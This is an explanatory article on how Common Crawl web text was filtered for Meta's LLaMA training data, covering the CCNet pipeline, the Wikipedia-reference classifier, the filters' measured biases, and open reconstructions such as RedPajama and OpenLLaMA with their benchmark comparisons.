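# Common Crawl in Meta's LLaMA: the CCNet pipeline, its open reconstructions and Meta's later data disclosure

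## What LLaMA was trained on

Common Crawl is a free public archive of web pages, and also the name of the small American nonprofit that maintains it. Gil Elbaz founded the organization in 2007 after leaving Google, where he had begun to worry about how much data the company held. Baack, in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), notes that Elbaz has chaired and financed it ever since. The archive is released periodically in snapshots. The latest, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), holds 2.20 billion pages fetched between November 6 and 19, or about 382 tebibytes uncompressed. All snapshots together contain more than 300 billion pages, according to the organization's home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*.

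Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that the crawl covers a very small part of the URLs that exist, though people often call it a copy of the internet. Since 2017 the crawler has ranked web domains mostly by how many direct and indirect links lead to them from other domains. A well-linked domain is more likely to get into a snapshot and contributes more of its pages. About half the URLs in a monthly crawl have already appeared in an earlier one, and most of the text is English. Apart from fighting spam, the staff do almost no curation by content, because they want the data to be useful to researchers studying subjects such as hate speech. Anyone training a language model on Common Crawl therefore has to filter it first.

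LLaMA is a family of language models that Meta released on February 24, 2023. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Meta trained the two larger models on 1.4 trillion tokens and the two smaller ones on 1 trillion. Researchers could apply for access, which Meta granted case by case under a noncommercial license.

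In the paper released with the models, Meta's researchers said they used only data that was publicly available and compatible with open-sourcing. They wanted to show that a model could match the best existing ones without proprietary datasets.

### The training mix

The shares, epochs and disk sizes below come from a single table in Meta's paper, which lists the seven sources in the mix. An epoch is one full pass through a source, and the epoch counts apply to the 1.4-trillion-token runs. The last column is derived and is not in the paper.

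| Source | Share of training tokens | Epochs | Disk size | Distinct tokens (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, cleaned with CCNet | 67.0% | 1.10 | 3.3 TB | 853 billion |
| C4 | 15.0% | 1.06 | 783 GB | 198 billion |
| GitHub | 4.5% | 0.64 | 328 GB | 98 billion |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 2.45 | 83 GB | 26 billion |
| Books | 4.5% | 2.23 | 85 GB | 28 billion |
| ArXiv | 2.5% | 1.06 | 92 GB | 33 billion |
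| Stack Exchange | 2.0% | 1.03 | 78 GB | 27 billion |

CCNet is a cleaning pipeline that Meta released as open source in 2019. The GitHub portion is code under permissive licenses, the ArXiv portion is the source files of scientific preprints, and the Stack Exchange portion comes from a network of question-and-answer sites. The books come from Project Gutenberg, whose titles are in the public domain, and from a collection called Books3.

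To get the derived column, multiply a source's share by 1.4 trillion, which gives the tokens the model read from it, and divide by the number of epochs. For Common Crawl:

$$\frac{0.67 \times 1.4\text{ trillion}}{1.10} \approx 853\text{ billion}$$

For Wikipedia, the model read 63 billion tokens in 2.45 passes, so the source itself holds about 26 billion.

Anyone can download C4, so it can be used to check this method. *Dolma*, a January 2024 paper by Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues on an open training corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, reports how many tokens their own copy of C4 contains when split with LLaMA's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The count was 198 billion, the same as the derived figure. This suggests that the method interprets the published shares and epochs correctly, though it doesn't verify the Common Crawl row.

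The seven sources add up to about 1.26 trillion distinct tokens, but Meta's researchers put the whole dataset at roughly 1.4 trillion. Their figure most likely counts tokens each time the model read them.

The epochs column also shows which sources Meta favored. Wikipedia and the books each make up only about 2% of the distinct text, but the model trained on them more than twice, which brings each up to 4.5% of training. It trained on only about two thirds of the GitHub data, and on the web text roughly once. The 7B and 13B models had the same shares but only 1 trillion tokens, so by the same arithmetic they trained on 670 billion tokens from Common Crawl, less than four fifths of what Meta had prepared.

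LLaMA was mainly an English model, with a small amount of training text in other languages. The researchers removed non-English pages from the Common Crawl portion, and Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card* places the model's 20 languages in the Wikipedia and book data, which together made up 9% of training, English included. Meta AI wrote in the announcement that it chose text from the 20 languages with the most speakers, focusing on Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. But the list includes Slovenian and Catalan and leaves out Chinese and Hindi, so the number of speakers can't have been the real criterion. Meta AI warns in the model card that users should expect better performance in English.

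### Common Crawl twice over

The second row of the table, C4, also comes from Common Crawl. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) introduced C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They built it from the text of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot to train a Google model called T5. Common Crawl is therefore the source of 82% of LLaMA's training tokens (67% plus 15%). Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) report in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that it makes up 60% of the data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

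Meta's researchers included two versions of Common Crawl because, they reported, using a variety of differently cleaned Common Crawl datasets improved performance in exploratory experiments. They gave no numbers, so readers can't judge the size of the gain.

The two versions differ mainly in how they decide that a page is worth keeping. CCNet relies on a statistical model of how closely a text resembles Wikipedia. The C4 team used fixed rules:

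- keep only lines that end in a punctuation mark and have at least three words;
- drop pages with fewer than five sentences;
- drop pages that contain the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or a curly bracket, which usually means computer code;
- drop pages with any word from a public list of obscene terms;
- where a run of three sentences occurs more than once in the dataset, keep one copy;
- drop pages that a language detector rates below 99% likely to be English.

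These rules could keep a well-written forum post that looks nothing like an encyclopedia entry and reject a Wikipedia-like page about programming because it contains a single bracket. The two filters may therefore pick up somewhat different parts of the web, and LLaMA may have gained from having both. The extra text may also have helped only because it added more training data.

Meta's CCNet data and C4 probably overlap considerably. C4 comes from an April 2019 snapshot, which falls within the 2017 to 2020 range of Meta's own snapshots, and Common Crawl revisits many of the same URLs. The paper describes no deduplication between sources. The derived token counts therefore cover distinct text only within each row, and a page that survived both cleaning processes is counted twice.

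C4, which Meta used unaltered for 15% of LLaMA's training data, is public, so outsiders have been able to examine it. Dodge and colleagues found that the website contributing the most text was Google's patent search, where some of the English is machine-translated. They also recovered the pages that the obscenity list had removed. In a sample of 100,000 of these, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters; other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. Using a model that estimates dialect, they calculated that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. They recommended against using such lists to build web datasets.

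### What "publicly available" covered

In early 2023, a table like Meta's was unusual for a model of this strength. Meta's researchers wrote that most existing models relied on data that was either private or undocumented, and they quoted "Books – 2TB" and "Social media conversations" as examples of how such data was described. OpenAI had published the proportions of GPT-3's training mix but, as Dodge and colleagues point out, never made the dataset available.

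Meta's researchers acknowledged several earlier models built on public data, including GPT-NeoX and BLOOM, but argued that none could compete with the best closed models. The developers of GPT-NeoX and BLOOM were more open about data than Meta, since they released their training text as well as their models. In a later version of their paper, Soldaini and colleagues count LLaMA among the few large efforts with transparent documentation of how the data was prepared, and summarize its status as "released model, unreleased data". The table was valuable because it listed the data sources for a leading model, most of which others could obtain.

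"Publicly available" meant that a person could download the data, not that the writers had agreed to its use. Books3 is the clearest example. Shawn Presser released that collection in 2020, according to the references in *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), and it became one of the 22 parts of The Pile, a larger open dataset. *The Pile* (2021) lists Books3 at about 101 gibibytes. Meta's paper names Books3 as a source and describes The Pile as a publicly available dataset for training language models. The whole books row in Meta's table, including Gutenberg, is 85 GB, which is less than Books3 alone in The Pile. Meta's researchers removed near-duplicate books, which may account for the difference, but they didn't report how much of the row came from each collection. Soldaini and colleagues left Books3 out of a corpus they intended to release because of the copyright cases around it. Their decision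 casts some doubt on Meta's claim to have used only data compatible with open-sourcing.

The phrase is also less clear-cut for Common Crawl. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes a November 2025 investigation in *The Atlantic* by Alex Reisner, who reported that the archive holds millions of news articles that readers typically have to pay for. Common Crawl says it collects freely available content and does not go behind paywalls.

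The gaps in Meta's description matter more than these questions of definition to someone trying to rebuild the dataset. The paper identifies the Common Crawl portion only as five snapshots "ranging from 2017 to 2020". Common Crawl released a snapshot roughly every month in those years, so dozens fit the description. Meta's researchers also added a classifier to CCNet to keep pages resembling those that Wikipedia cites as references. They described it in one sentence, without saying how many pages they trained it on or how strictly they applied it. Meta AI's model card adds only that it was a linear classifier built with fastText, a fast library for sorting text into categories. These omissions would matter much less if Meta had released the 3.3 terabytes of cleaned text, but it did not.

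### The measured biases

Meta's researchers tested their models for bias and toxic output because so much of the training data came from the web. One of the tests, CrowS-Pairs, pairs a sentence expressing a stereotype with a variant that doesn't. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability, so 50 would mean no preference. LLaMA-65B averaged 66.6, slightly better than GPT-3 at 67.2 and OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model, at 69.5. It did clearly worse on religion, scoring 79.0 against 73.3 for GPT-3 and 68.6 for OPT, and the researchers also singled out age and gender. They expected these biases to come from Common Crawl, despite several filtering steps.

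This is only a reasonable guess, because the paper contains no experiment that varies the amount of Common Crawl text or the way it was filtered. The scores also don't consistently follow the share of web data. On race, LLaMA scored 57.0 and GPT-3 64.7, though Common Crawl made up a larger share of LLaMA's mix. The models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence in either direction. When the researchers asked for polite and respectful completions, the 65B model's average toxicity score was 0.141 and the 7B model's was 0.081, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both models had the same training mix, though the larger one was trained on more of it, so the choice of sources can't by itself explain the gap.

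C4 let outsiders compare a model's behavior with the text it was trained on. Dodge and colleagues tested a question-answering model built on T5 and found that it favored "Jewish" over "Arab" when matching ethnicities with good or bad traits. They then searched C4 and found that 73.2% of the sentiment-bearing words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". They noted that this showed a correlation, not a cause. Nobody outside Meta could run the same search on the text that made up 67% of LLaMA's training. Establishing a cause would require a second model trained on different web text, and Meta had trained only one model of each size.

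## How CCNet and the Wikipedia-reference classifier select web pages

CCNet processes one Common Crawl snapshot at a time. It removes repeated passages, sorts the pages by language and scores each page on how closely it resembles Wikipedia. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) describe these steps in *CCNet* and report the results for the February 2019 snapshot.

### From snapshot to scored pages

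Common Crawl publishes each page in several formats, and CCNet starts from the one that contains only the extracted text. The February 2019 snapshot was 24 TB in that format, and CCNet split it into 1,600 files, called shards, with about 1.6 million pages each.

An invented page from a local history site shows what happens next. It has four paragraphs:

- Home | About us | Contact
- We use cookies to improve your experience.
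- The iron bridge opened in 1887 and carried trains until 1962.
- Page last updated 14 March 2018

CCNet makes a copy of each paragraph in lower case, replaces every digit with 0, and removes punctuation and accents. A paragraph about a bridge, for example, might become "the iron bridge opened in 0000 and carried trains until 0000". CCNet then runs the copy through SHA-1, a function that turns any text into a number of fixed length, and keeps the first 64 bits as a fingerprint. Identical texts always have the same fingerprint and different texts almost never do, so CCNet can find repeated paragraphs by comparing fingerprints.

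CCNet removes paragraphs that also occur on other pages. The menu and the cookie notice appear on many sites, so it removes both. It also removes the date line, because "Page last updated 27 March 2016" has the same simplified form. Only the sentence about the bridge is left. Perone points out in *Large language model data pipelines and Common Crawl* (2023) that CCNet uses the simplified copy only for comparison, so the sentence keeps its capitals and dates. Duplicated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in the snapshot.

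CCNet next identifies the page's language with a fastText classifier, which uses short sequences of characters to give the page a score between 0 and 1 for each of 176 languages. CCNet files the page under the highest-scoring language if that score is above 0.5, and otherwise discards it. The bridge page might score 0.97 for English.

CCNet then compares the text with Wikipedia. It uses a 5-gram model, which estimates the probability of each token from the four tokens before it, based on how often such sequences occur in Wikipedia. Wenzek and colleagues trained one for each of 48 languages. The score is the model's perplexity on the text:

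$$\text{perplexity} = 10^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_{10} p(w_i \mid w_{i-4},\dots,w_{i-1})}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 300 means that, on average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 300 equally likely tokens. A script on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code, applies this formula to whole pages with one of CCNet's models. It adds up the log probabilities of all the lines and divides by their total length.

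If the bridge sentence has 14 tokens and their log probabilities add up to −35, its perplexity is $10^{35/14} = 10^{2.5}$, or about 316. The log probabilities for a forum comment of the same length, such as "lol same, mine bricked itself right after the update", might add up to −49, for a perplexity of $10^{3.5}$, or about 3,162.

Finally, CCNet divides the documents in each language into three groups of equal size: the head (lowest perplexity), the middle and the tail. The cutoffs differ between languages, partly because some Wikipedias are small. The English model had over 40 times as much training text as the Gujarati one. If the English cutoffs were 400 and 1,000, the bridge page would be in the head and the forum comment in the tail.

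The whole run took about nine hours on 5,000 processor cores. It produced 706 million English documents with 532 billion tokens. Russian came second with 101 billion tokens.

### What the CCNet team tested

CCNet's deduplication removes more text when it compares paragraphs across more shards. Wenzek and colleagues found that 42% of characters remained when they compared paragraphs within a single shard, and 28% when they compared across 100 shards. Comparing more shards takes more memory, because the paragraphs' fingerprints must stay in memory during the comparison. The team settled on blocks of 50 shards, about 3% of the snapshot, with 1.5 billion fingerprints that take up 40 GB.

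CCNet removes duplicate text before identifying each page's language because many non-English pages carry English menus and cookie warnings. When that text was left in, the language classifier often labeled these pages as English or failed to identify their language. Removing it first increased the number of documents found in many smaller languages.

To check whether perplexity tracks quality, the team trained word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) separately on the head, middle and tail, then tested them on analogies such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to what?" The English scores were 77.9 for the head, 74.2 for the middle and 62.0 for the tail. In Polish they were 65.3, 62.8 and 59.9. From head to tail, the English score fell further on grammatical analogies (75.3 to 57.3) than on analogies of meaning (81.2 to 68.1), so an advantage for encyclopedic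 text on factual questions can't fully explain the drop.

The second test used BERT, a Google language model that was standard at the time. The team trained it on either Wikipedia or the head of their Common Crawl data, in four languages, and tested whether it could tell if one sentence follows from another. The Common Crawl versions averaged 75.9% accuracy and the Wikipedia versions 72.6%. The largest gain was in Urdu (64.3% against 57.3%), where the Common Crawl set was about 20 times the size of Wikipedia. The gap was 2.2 points in English, the only language where the two sets had roughly equal amounts of text.

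This is decent evidence that filtered web text can replace Wikipedia as training data. It provides little evidence about the filter's effect, because the team didn't train a BERT model on unfiltered Common Crawl for comparison. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) cites a 2020 result in which a perplexity-filtered dataset did worse than unfiltered Common Crawl on some tasks.

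### The classifier that LLaMA added

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that they trained their extra linear classifier on pages used as references in Wikipedia and randomly sampled pages, and discarded every page it didn't classify as a reference.

A fastText classifier of this kind represents each word by a vector and averages the vectors over the page. Calling that average $x$, it computes

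$$p(\text{reference}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the references score close to 1 and the random pages close to 0. A page passes if its score is above a chosen threshold. The bridge page might get 0.7, since Wikipedia editors do cite local history sites, and a page selling garden lamps 0.05.

CCNet assigns low perplexity to pages worded like an encyclopedia, while the classifier gives high scores to pages whose vocabulary resembles that of the pages Wikipedia editors cite. Those cited pages, such as news reports, can read quite differently from Wikipedia.

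The classifier is hard to reproduce because Meta published neither the proportion of random pages in its training set nor the score threshold. Training lowers the scores of random pages, even those that would make good references. The more random pages the training set contains, the lower a typical page scores.

It's also unclear how Meta used the perplexity scores. CCNet itself discards nothing based on perplexity, because Wenzek and colleagues thought some of the tail could be useful for specific applications. Touvron and colleagues write that the pipeline filters out low-quality content with an n-gram model, so they presumably dropped at least the tail, but they don't say which groups they kept. Perone guesses that Meta applied the perplexity filter cautiously and relied on the classifier for the rest.

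Judging by the published sizes, Meta's researchers probably kept the middle as well as the head. English text from the February 2019 snapshot came to 1.96 TB, so five similar snapshots would hold about 9.8 TB. LLaMA's Common Crawl portion was 3.3 TB, about a third of that. Keeping only the head would already have cut the text to about a third, leaving the classifier almost nothing to remove. If the researchers kept the middle too, the classifier discarded around half of what reached it. This estimate could be well off, since snapshots vary in size.

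### Copies and old text that get through

CCNet removes duplicate paragraphs only within blocks of 50 shards, 32 per snapshot, and processes each snapshot separately. If Meta kept these settings for LLaMA, up to 160 copies of a paragraph could survive across five snapshots. Wenzek and colleagues considered this a small problem, writing that monthly snapshots overlap little in content. But according to Baack, about half the URLs in each crawl are repeats, and many pages won't have changed much between visits.

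The fingerprints also miss near-copies, because changing one letter in a paragraph gives it a completely different fingerprint. In *LSHBloom*, Khan, Underwood and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on sets of 50,000 scientific texts. They created duplicates by extracting the same article with different tools or by cutting it off at a random point. They adapted CCNet's method to whole documents, flagging a text when more than a fifth of its paragraphs had already occurred. CCNet and the other paragraph-based method they tested found a far smaller share of the duplicates than the other methods. MinHash, a widely used method that estimates how much of their wording two documents share, found between 70% and 90%. The test puts CCNet at a disadvantage, because different extraction tools introduce small errors throughout a text, while websites often copy each other word for word.

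Leftover copies appear to have affected LLaMA. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured the perplexity of each tested model, rather than of CCNet's 5-gram model, on every version. The month with the lowest perplexity indicates which version the model learned best. For LLaMA, that month fell between 2017 and 2020, the years of its Common Crawl snapshots, although Meta had deliberately included a Wikipedia copy from summer 2022 and made more than two passes over it in training.

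Cheng and colleagues couldn't search LLaMA's training data for the cause, so they searched RedPajama, an open reconstruction of it. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama were versions older than the official copy from March 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, where even a new snapshot contains a lot of old text. The part that had been deduplicated by paragraph still contained exact duplicates of whole documents. Training on a later copy of Wikipedia therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's knowledge is up to date if the web data contains many older versions of the same articles.

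### Whose pages the filters remove

Wenzek and colleagues noticed that some valid text ended up in the tail because its vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's. They mention blog comments that read like speech and specialized forums full of jargon.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied this on a much larger scale. They gathered 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page, used that page to work out who was behind each site, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. One filter was CCNet's English perplexity model. Another was a reconstruction of LLaMA's classifier, which they trained on up to 300 million tokens of pages cited by the English Wikipedia and about as much random Common Crawl text. They then calculated which pages would remain if a filter kept only the top-scoring tenth, and which would be lost if it removed only the lowest-scoring tenth.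 If a filter's scores were unrelated to topic, it would keep 10% of the pages on every topic in the first case and remove 10% in the second.

| Filter | Topics most often in the top tenth | Topics most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-reference classifier (rebuilt) | News and media 28%, clubs 23%, music 23% | Blogs 21%, furniture and jewelry 20%, homes 19% |
| CCNet perplexity | Law 24%, research and universities 20%, religion 19% | Fashion 24%, online stores 23%, equipment 21% |

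The perplexity model mostly penalized pages that list products. Its scores by topic correlated strongly with those of fastText's English detector (0.86), so it may partly measure whether a page consists of ordinary English sentences. The rebuilt classifier gave personal blogs the lowest scores. It put 32% of pages by news correspondents in the top tenth and 25% of pages by quilters in the bottom tenth. Both filters also gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations.

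Lucy and colleagues ran each filter separately, whereas Meta applied one after the other, and they used their own version of Meta's classifier. Their results are still the best available indication of what LLaMA's filter did, because they trained their classifier on the same kind of examples.

### Comparing filters by training models

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DCLM, a benchmark that judges such filters by how well the resulting models perform. It keeps the model and training procedure fixed and changes only the data. Its main score, CORE, averages 22 tasks and runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers.

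They first trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens of web text. The score was 27.5 without a model-based filter, 29.0 with perplexity filtering and 30.2 with a fastText classifier. Some other approaches lowered the score, including keeping the pages with the most important incoming links (26.1). The perplexity scores came from a small neural network trained on Wikipedia, books and academic papers, so this tested CCNet's idea but not its 5-gram model.

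With 6.9-billion-parameter models and 138 billion tokens, Li and colleagues then varied the positive examples for the classifier, each time keeping the top 10% of pages:

| Positive examples | CORE |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following examples plus popular answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, similar to GPT-3's filter | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
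| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

The choice of examples changed scores by up to 6.3 points, compared with the 1.2 points between perplexity and fastText in the smaller test. RefinedWeb, a public dataset built without such a classifier, scored 36.9 at the same model size, so selecting for likeness to Wikipedia may not have helped. Li and colleagues didn't test LLaMA's exact choice, pages that Wikipedia cites. They also had too little computing power to study how much scores vary between runs, so the small gaps may be noise.

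They also found that text extracted from the original HTML scored 24.1 or 24.5, depending on the tool, against 20.7 for Common Crawl's ready-made text, which CCNet uses. That gain is larger than any filter achieved with models of the same size. Adding Wikipedia, books, code and other sources in LLaMA's proportions raised the score for C4 from 23.7 to 25.9 but lowered the score for their own best-filtered data from 31.1 to 29.9. LLaMA's hand-picked sources may have helped partly because its web text wasn't filtered very well.

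The winning classifier is also biased. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the classifier's positive examples are mostly instructions and questions with answers. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilt the classifier, examined extreme cases and found some well-written news articles at the very bottom of the ranking, with a 0% probability of being high quality. The classifier had apparently learned to recognize the question-and-answer format. News was the topic that did best under the rebuilt LLaMA classifier, so the two filters would score the same article very differently. Both measure how closely a page resembles their positive examples, so it is misleading to call their scores "quality".

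### What Meta changed for Llama 3

Meta was still using versions of both steps in 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which doesn't name the sources of its web data, the team removed any line that appeared more than 6 times in a group of 30 million documents. They checked the results by hand and found that this removed some good but common text along with the menus and cookie warnings. They kept the rule because their evaluations showed strong improvements, though they gave no figures.

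They also fixed several of CCNet's weaknesses. They kept only the most recent version of each URL across the whole dataset, which should reduce outdated text, and used MinHash to remove near-copies of whole documents. They wrote their own software to extract text from HTML.

Meta's researchers later tried two kinds of quality filter. One was a fastText classifier that, as in LLaMA, predicts whether Wikipedia would cite a text. For the other, newer method, they described their quality requirements to Llama 2's chat model and had it label whether sample documents met them. They then trained DistilRoberta, a much smaller language model that takes less compute to run, to predict those labels, and used it to score every document. This method lets developers describe what they want instead of collecting good examples, but the results depend on Llama 2's labels. The researchers compared several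 configurations of these filters but did not publish the scores or say whether the one they chose included the Wikipedia-reference classifier.

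## How outside groups rebuilt the dataset

Meta's license barred commercial use of LLaMA, so developers who wanted a freely usable equivalent had to recreate the training data and train their own model. On April 17, 2023, less than two months after Meta's release, Willison (2023) reported that a collaboration called RedPajama had published an attempt to recreate the dataset. Its members included the companies Together and Ontocord.ai, research groups at Stanford and ETH Zurich, and the Mila institute in Quebec.

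### Guessing what Meta left out

Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain in *RedPajama* how they built this first version, RedPajama-V1. Meta's paper described each source in about one paragraph, and they list six points they had to decide for themselves, three of which concern Common Crawl.

Weber and colleagues first had to pick five snapshots. They took one from each year from 2019 to 2023, whereas Meta's came from 2017 to 2020, so three of the five are newer than anything in LLaMA's Common Crawl portion. They describe their choices as the first snapshot of each year, although the 2019 one dates from July. They kept the head and middle of CCNet's output and dropped the tail.

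To rebuild the Wikipedia-reference classifier, the RedPajama team extracted 38 million URLs from the English Wikipedia and crawled 300,000 of the pages, less than 1% of the total. They cleaned these pages with CCNet and trained a fastText model on them. The negative examples were random Common Crawl samples, according to the dataset's documentation, *RedPajama Data 1T*.

RedPajama's developers then discarded every page that scored below 0.25, because this cut-off left about as much text as Meta had reported. A page with a score of 0.25 is, by the classifier's estimate, three times as likely to be a random page as a reference. Meta's rule of keeping only pages classified as references would normally mean a cut-off of 0.5, which would have made RedPajama smaller than LLaMA's Common Crawl portion. Meta's classifier therefore probably gave higher scores, or Meta started with more text. Matching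 the size is also a weak check, because two filters can keep the same amount of text from different pages.

The table compares RedPajama-V1 with the distinct tokens implied by the shares and epochs in Meta's paper.

| Source | LLaMA (derived) | RedPajama-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 853 billion | 878 billion |
| C4 | 198 billion | 175 billion |
| GitHub | 98 billion | 59 billion |
| Books | 28 billion | 26 billion |
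| ArXiv | 33 billion | 28 billion |
| Wikipedia | 26 billion | 24 billion |
| Stack Exchange | 27 billion | 20 billion |
| Total | 1.26 trillion | 1.2 trillion |

The C4 figures should match, since both teams used the same public dataset. They probably differ because the teams counted tokens with different tokenizers, with RedPajama's producing about 12% fewer tokens from the same text. If that ratio holds for other web pages, RedPajama's 878 billion Common Crawl tokens would be about 990 billion with LLaMA's tokenizer, about 16% more than Meta's Common Crawl portion.

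The GitHub portion is much smaller than Meta's, though some of the gap may come from tokenizers, which differ more on code than on prose. Meta said it filtered out low-quality files but didn't give its full rules, so Weber and colleagues wrote their own. For example, they removed files with any line longer than 1,000 characters and files in which fewer than a quarter of the characters were letters or digits. Their Wikipedia copy was also several months newer than Meta's.

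RedPajama-V1 originally included Books3, but the team took it down because of copyright issues. They withdrew the whole books portion, including the public-domain titles from Project Gutenberg, so anyone who downloads the dataset today gets six of LLaMA's seven sources.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) avoided the problem by using only public-domain and openly licensed text. It introduced an eight-terabyte collection from 30 sources and two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it. The models performed competitively with LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B, so Books3 was evidently not essential for a model of that size and quality, at least with the methods of 2025.

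### Did the copy work as well as the original?

The RedPajama team tested its dataset by training the RedPajama-INCITE models on it. The 7B version and LLaMA-7B were each trained on about 1 trillion tokens. On HELM, a set of 16 Stanford benchmark tasks that includes question answering, summarization and ranking search results, the RedPajama model averaged 0.431, compared with 0.472 for LLaMA-7B.

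This gap can't be attributed to the data alone, because the training differed too. The team used Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory whose older chips don't support bf16, the number format that modern training recipes rely on. They had to use FP16, another 16-bit format, and a lower learning rate, so each training step changed the model less. According to Together AI's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023), they also gave the 7B model the architecture and tokenizer of Pythia-7B, an earlier open model, instead of LLaMA's.

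They chose that architecture to compare RedPajama with The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia-7B. After 300 billion tokens, the full length of Pythia's training, the two models were about equal. After 440 billion, the RedPajama model scored 0.416 on HELM, compared with Pythia's 0.400. Together AI concluded that RedPajama was the better dataset, but the comparison is roughly a draw. By then the RedPajama model had trained on almost 50% more text than Pythia. However, it was still at a high learning rate, which usually holds scores down, while Pythia had finished its training schedule.

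The individual HELM scores are also inconclusive. Weber and colleagues write that their 7B model falls behind LLaMA-7B only on tasks scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, and they suspect that FP16 is the cause. LLaMA-7B leads by an average of 0.098 on the four tasks of this kind, but it also leads on ten of the other twelve, with an average lead of 0.022 across all twelve.

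On a second set of eight tasks, the two models appear tied, at 0.6882 for RedPajama and 0.6881 for LLaMA. This result depends on a suspiciously low score of 0.5253 for LLaMA-7B on ARC-easy, a test of school science questions. Pythia-7B scored 0.6338 on the same test, although it did worse than LLaMA-7B on the harder version.

Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, two Berkeley researchers, report a likely explanation in OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA*. They measured LLaMA-7B's accuracy on ARC-easy as 0.68, or 0.52 after adjusting for answer length. The RedPajama team seems to have listed the adjusted score for LLaMA and the unadjusted one for its own model. With the unadjusted score, LLaMA-7B would average about 0.707 and lead RedPajama's model by 0.019.

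Geng and Liu had also run a more controlled test of the data, training OpenLLaMA on RedPajama with LLaMA's architecture, number of training steps and learning-rate schedule. They wrote that the dataset was the only difference, although they also had to train their own tokenizer. Their 7B model averaged 0.55 over 21 measurements, against 0.53 for LLaMA-7B.

Most of this lead comes from an odd result on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a passage. OpenLLaMA's plain accuracy was 0.63 and LLaMA's was 0.36, but their length-adjusted scores were nearly equal at 0.72 and 0.73. Without the plain HellaSwag score, both models average 0.54. The researchers had already left out two tasks because OpenLLaMA did suspiciously well on them, possibly from having the answers in its training data. Even so, the comparison is the best evidence that RedPajama was about as useful as Meta's original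 for a model of this size, though it doesn't show that the two datasets contain similar pages.

### What other developers took from RedPajama

Later projects reused parts of RedPajama-V1. LAION's *INTRODUCING OPENLM* (2023) presents a 7B model whose training mix was 72.6% RedPajama, with most of the rest from The Pile. After training on 1.25 trillion tokens, the model averaged 0.61 across 11 tasks, compared with 0.64 for LLaMA-7B. It trailed LLaMA-7B most on *Jeopardy!* trivia questions, where it scored 0.21 and LLaMA-7B scored 0.33.

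MPT-7B, which the company MosaicML released for commercial use in May 2023, also averaged 0.64 in that comparison. On HELM, however, it scored 0.444, below LLaMA-7B's 0.472. The choice of tasks can therefore create or remove gaps of a few points between these models, and it may partly explain the gap between RedPajama-INCITE and LLaMA.

SlimPajama is a version of RedPajama-V1 with further cleaning and more duplicates removed. Weber and colleagues list it at 0.9 TB, against 3.0 TB for the original, although file sizes also depend on compression. The Allen Institute's Dolma corpus began with its own selection of sources, including Reddit posts and many more scientific papers. Its first version had about 3.1 trillion tokens, 81% of them from Common Crawl, so its mix of web text and other sources was close to LLaMA's. A later version added RedPajama's ArXiv and Stack Exchange portions.

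Developers had less reason to reuse RedPajama's web text once better alternatives appeared. According to SourcePulse's *open_llama*, the developers of OpenLLaMA combined parts of RedPajama with data from Falcon, another family of open models, and StarCoder, a code project, for their second version.

### Leaving the filtering to the user

The RedPajama team also moved away from Meta's recipe. For RedPajama-V2, they ran CCNet on all 84 snapshots from 2014 to April 2023 and kept documents in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They kept CCNet's tail bucket as well as the head and middle, which brought the dataset to 113 billion documents and over 100 trillion tokens.

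They attached 46 quality signals to each document in the head and middle instead of choosing a filter. These include its perplexity, the proportion of repeated phrases, the number of words from an obscenity list and the score from the V1 reference classifier. Developers can combine the signals to imitate C4's rules or LLaMA's filter, or to try something new, without processing Common Crawl again. The team also supplied lists of exact duplicates and fingerprints for finding near-copies. Removing the exact duplicates cut the English head and middle from 37.0 to 20.5 trillion tokens, which suggests that much repeated text remains when CCNet processes each snapshot separately.

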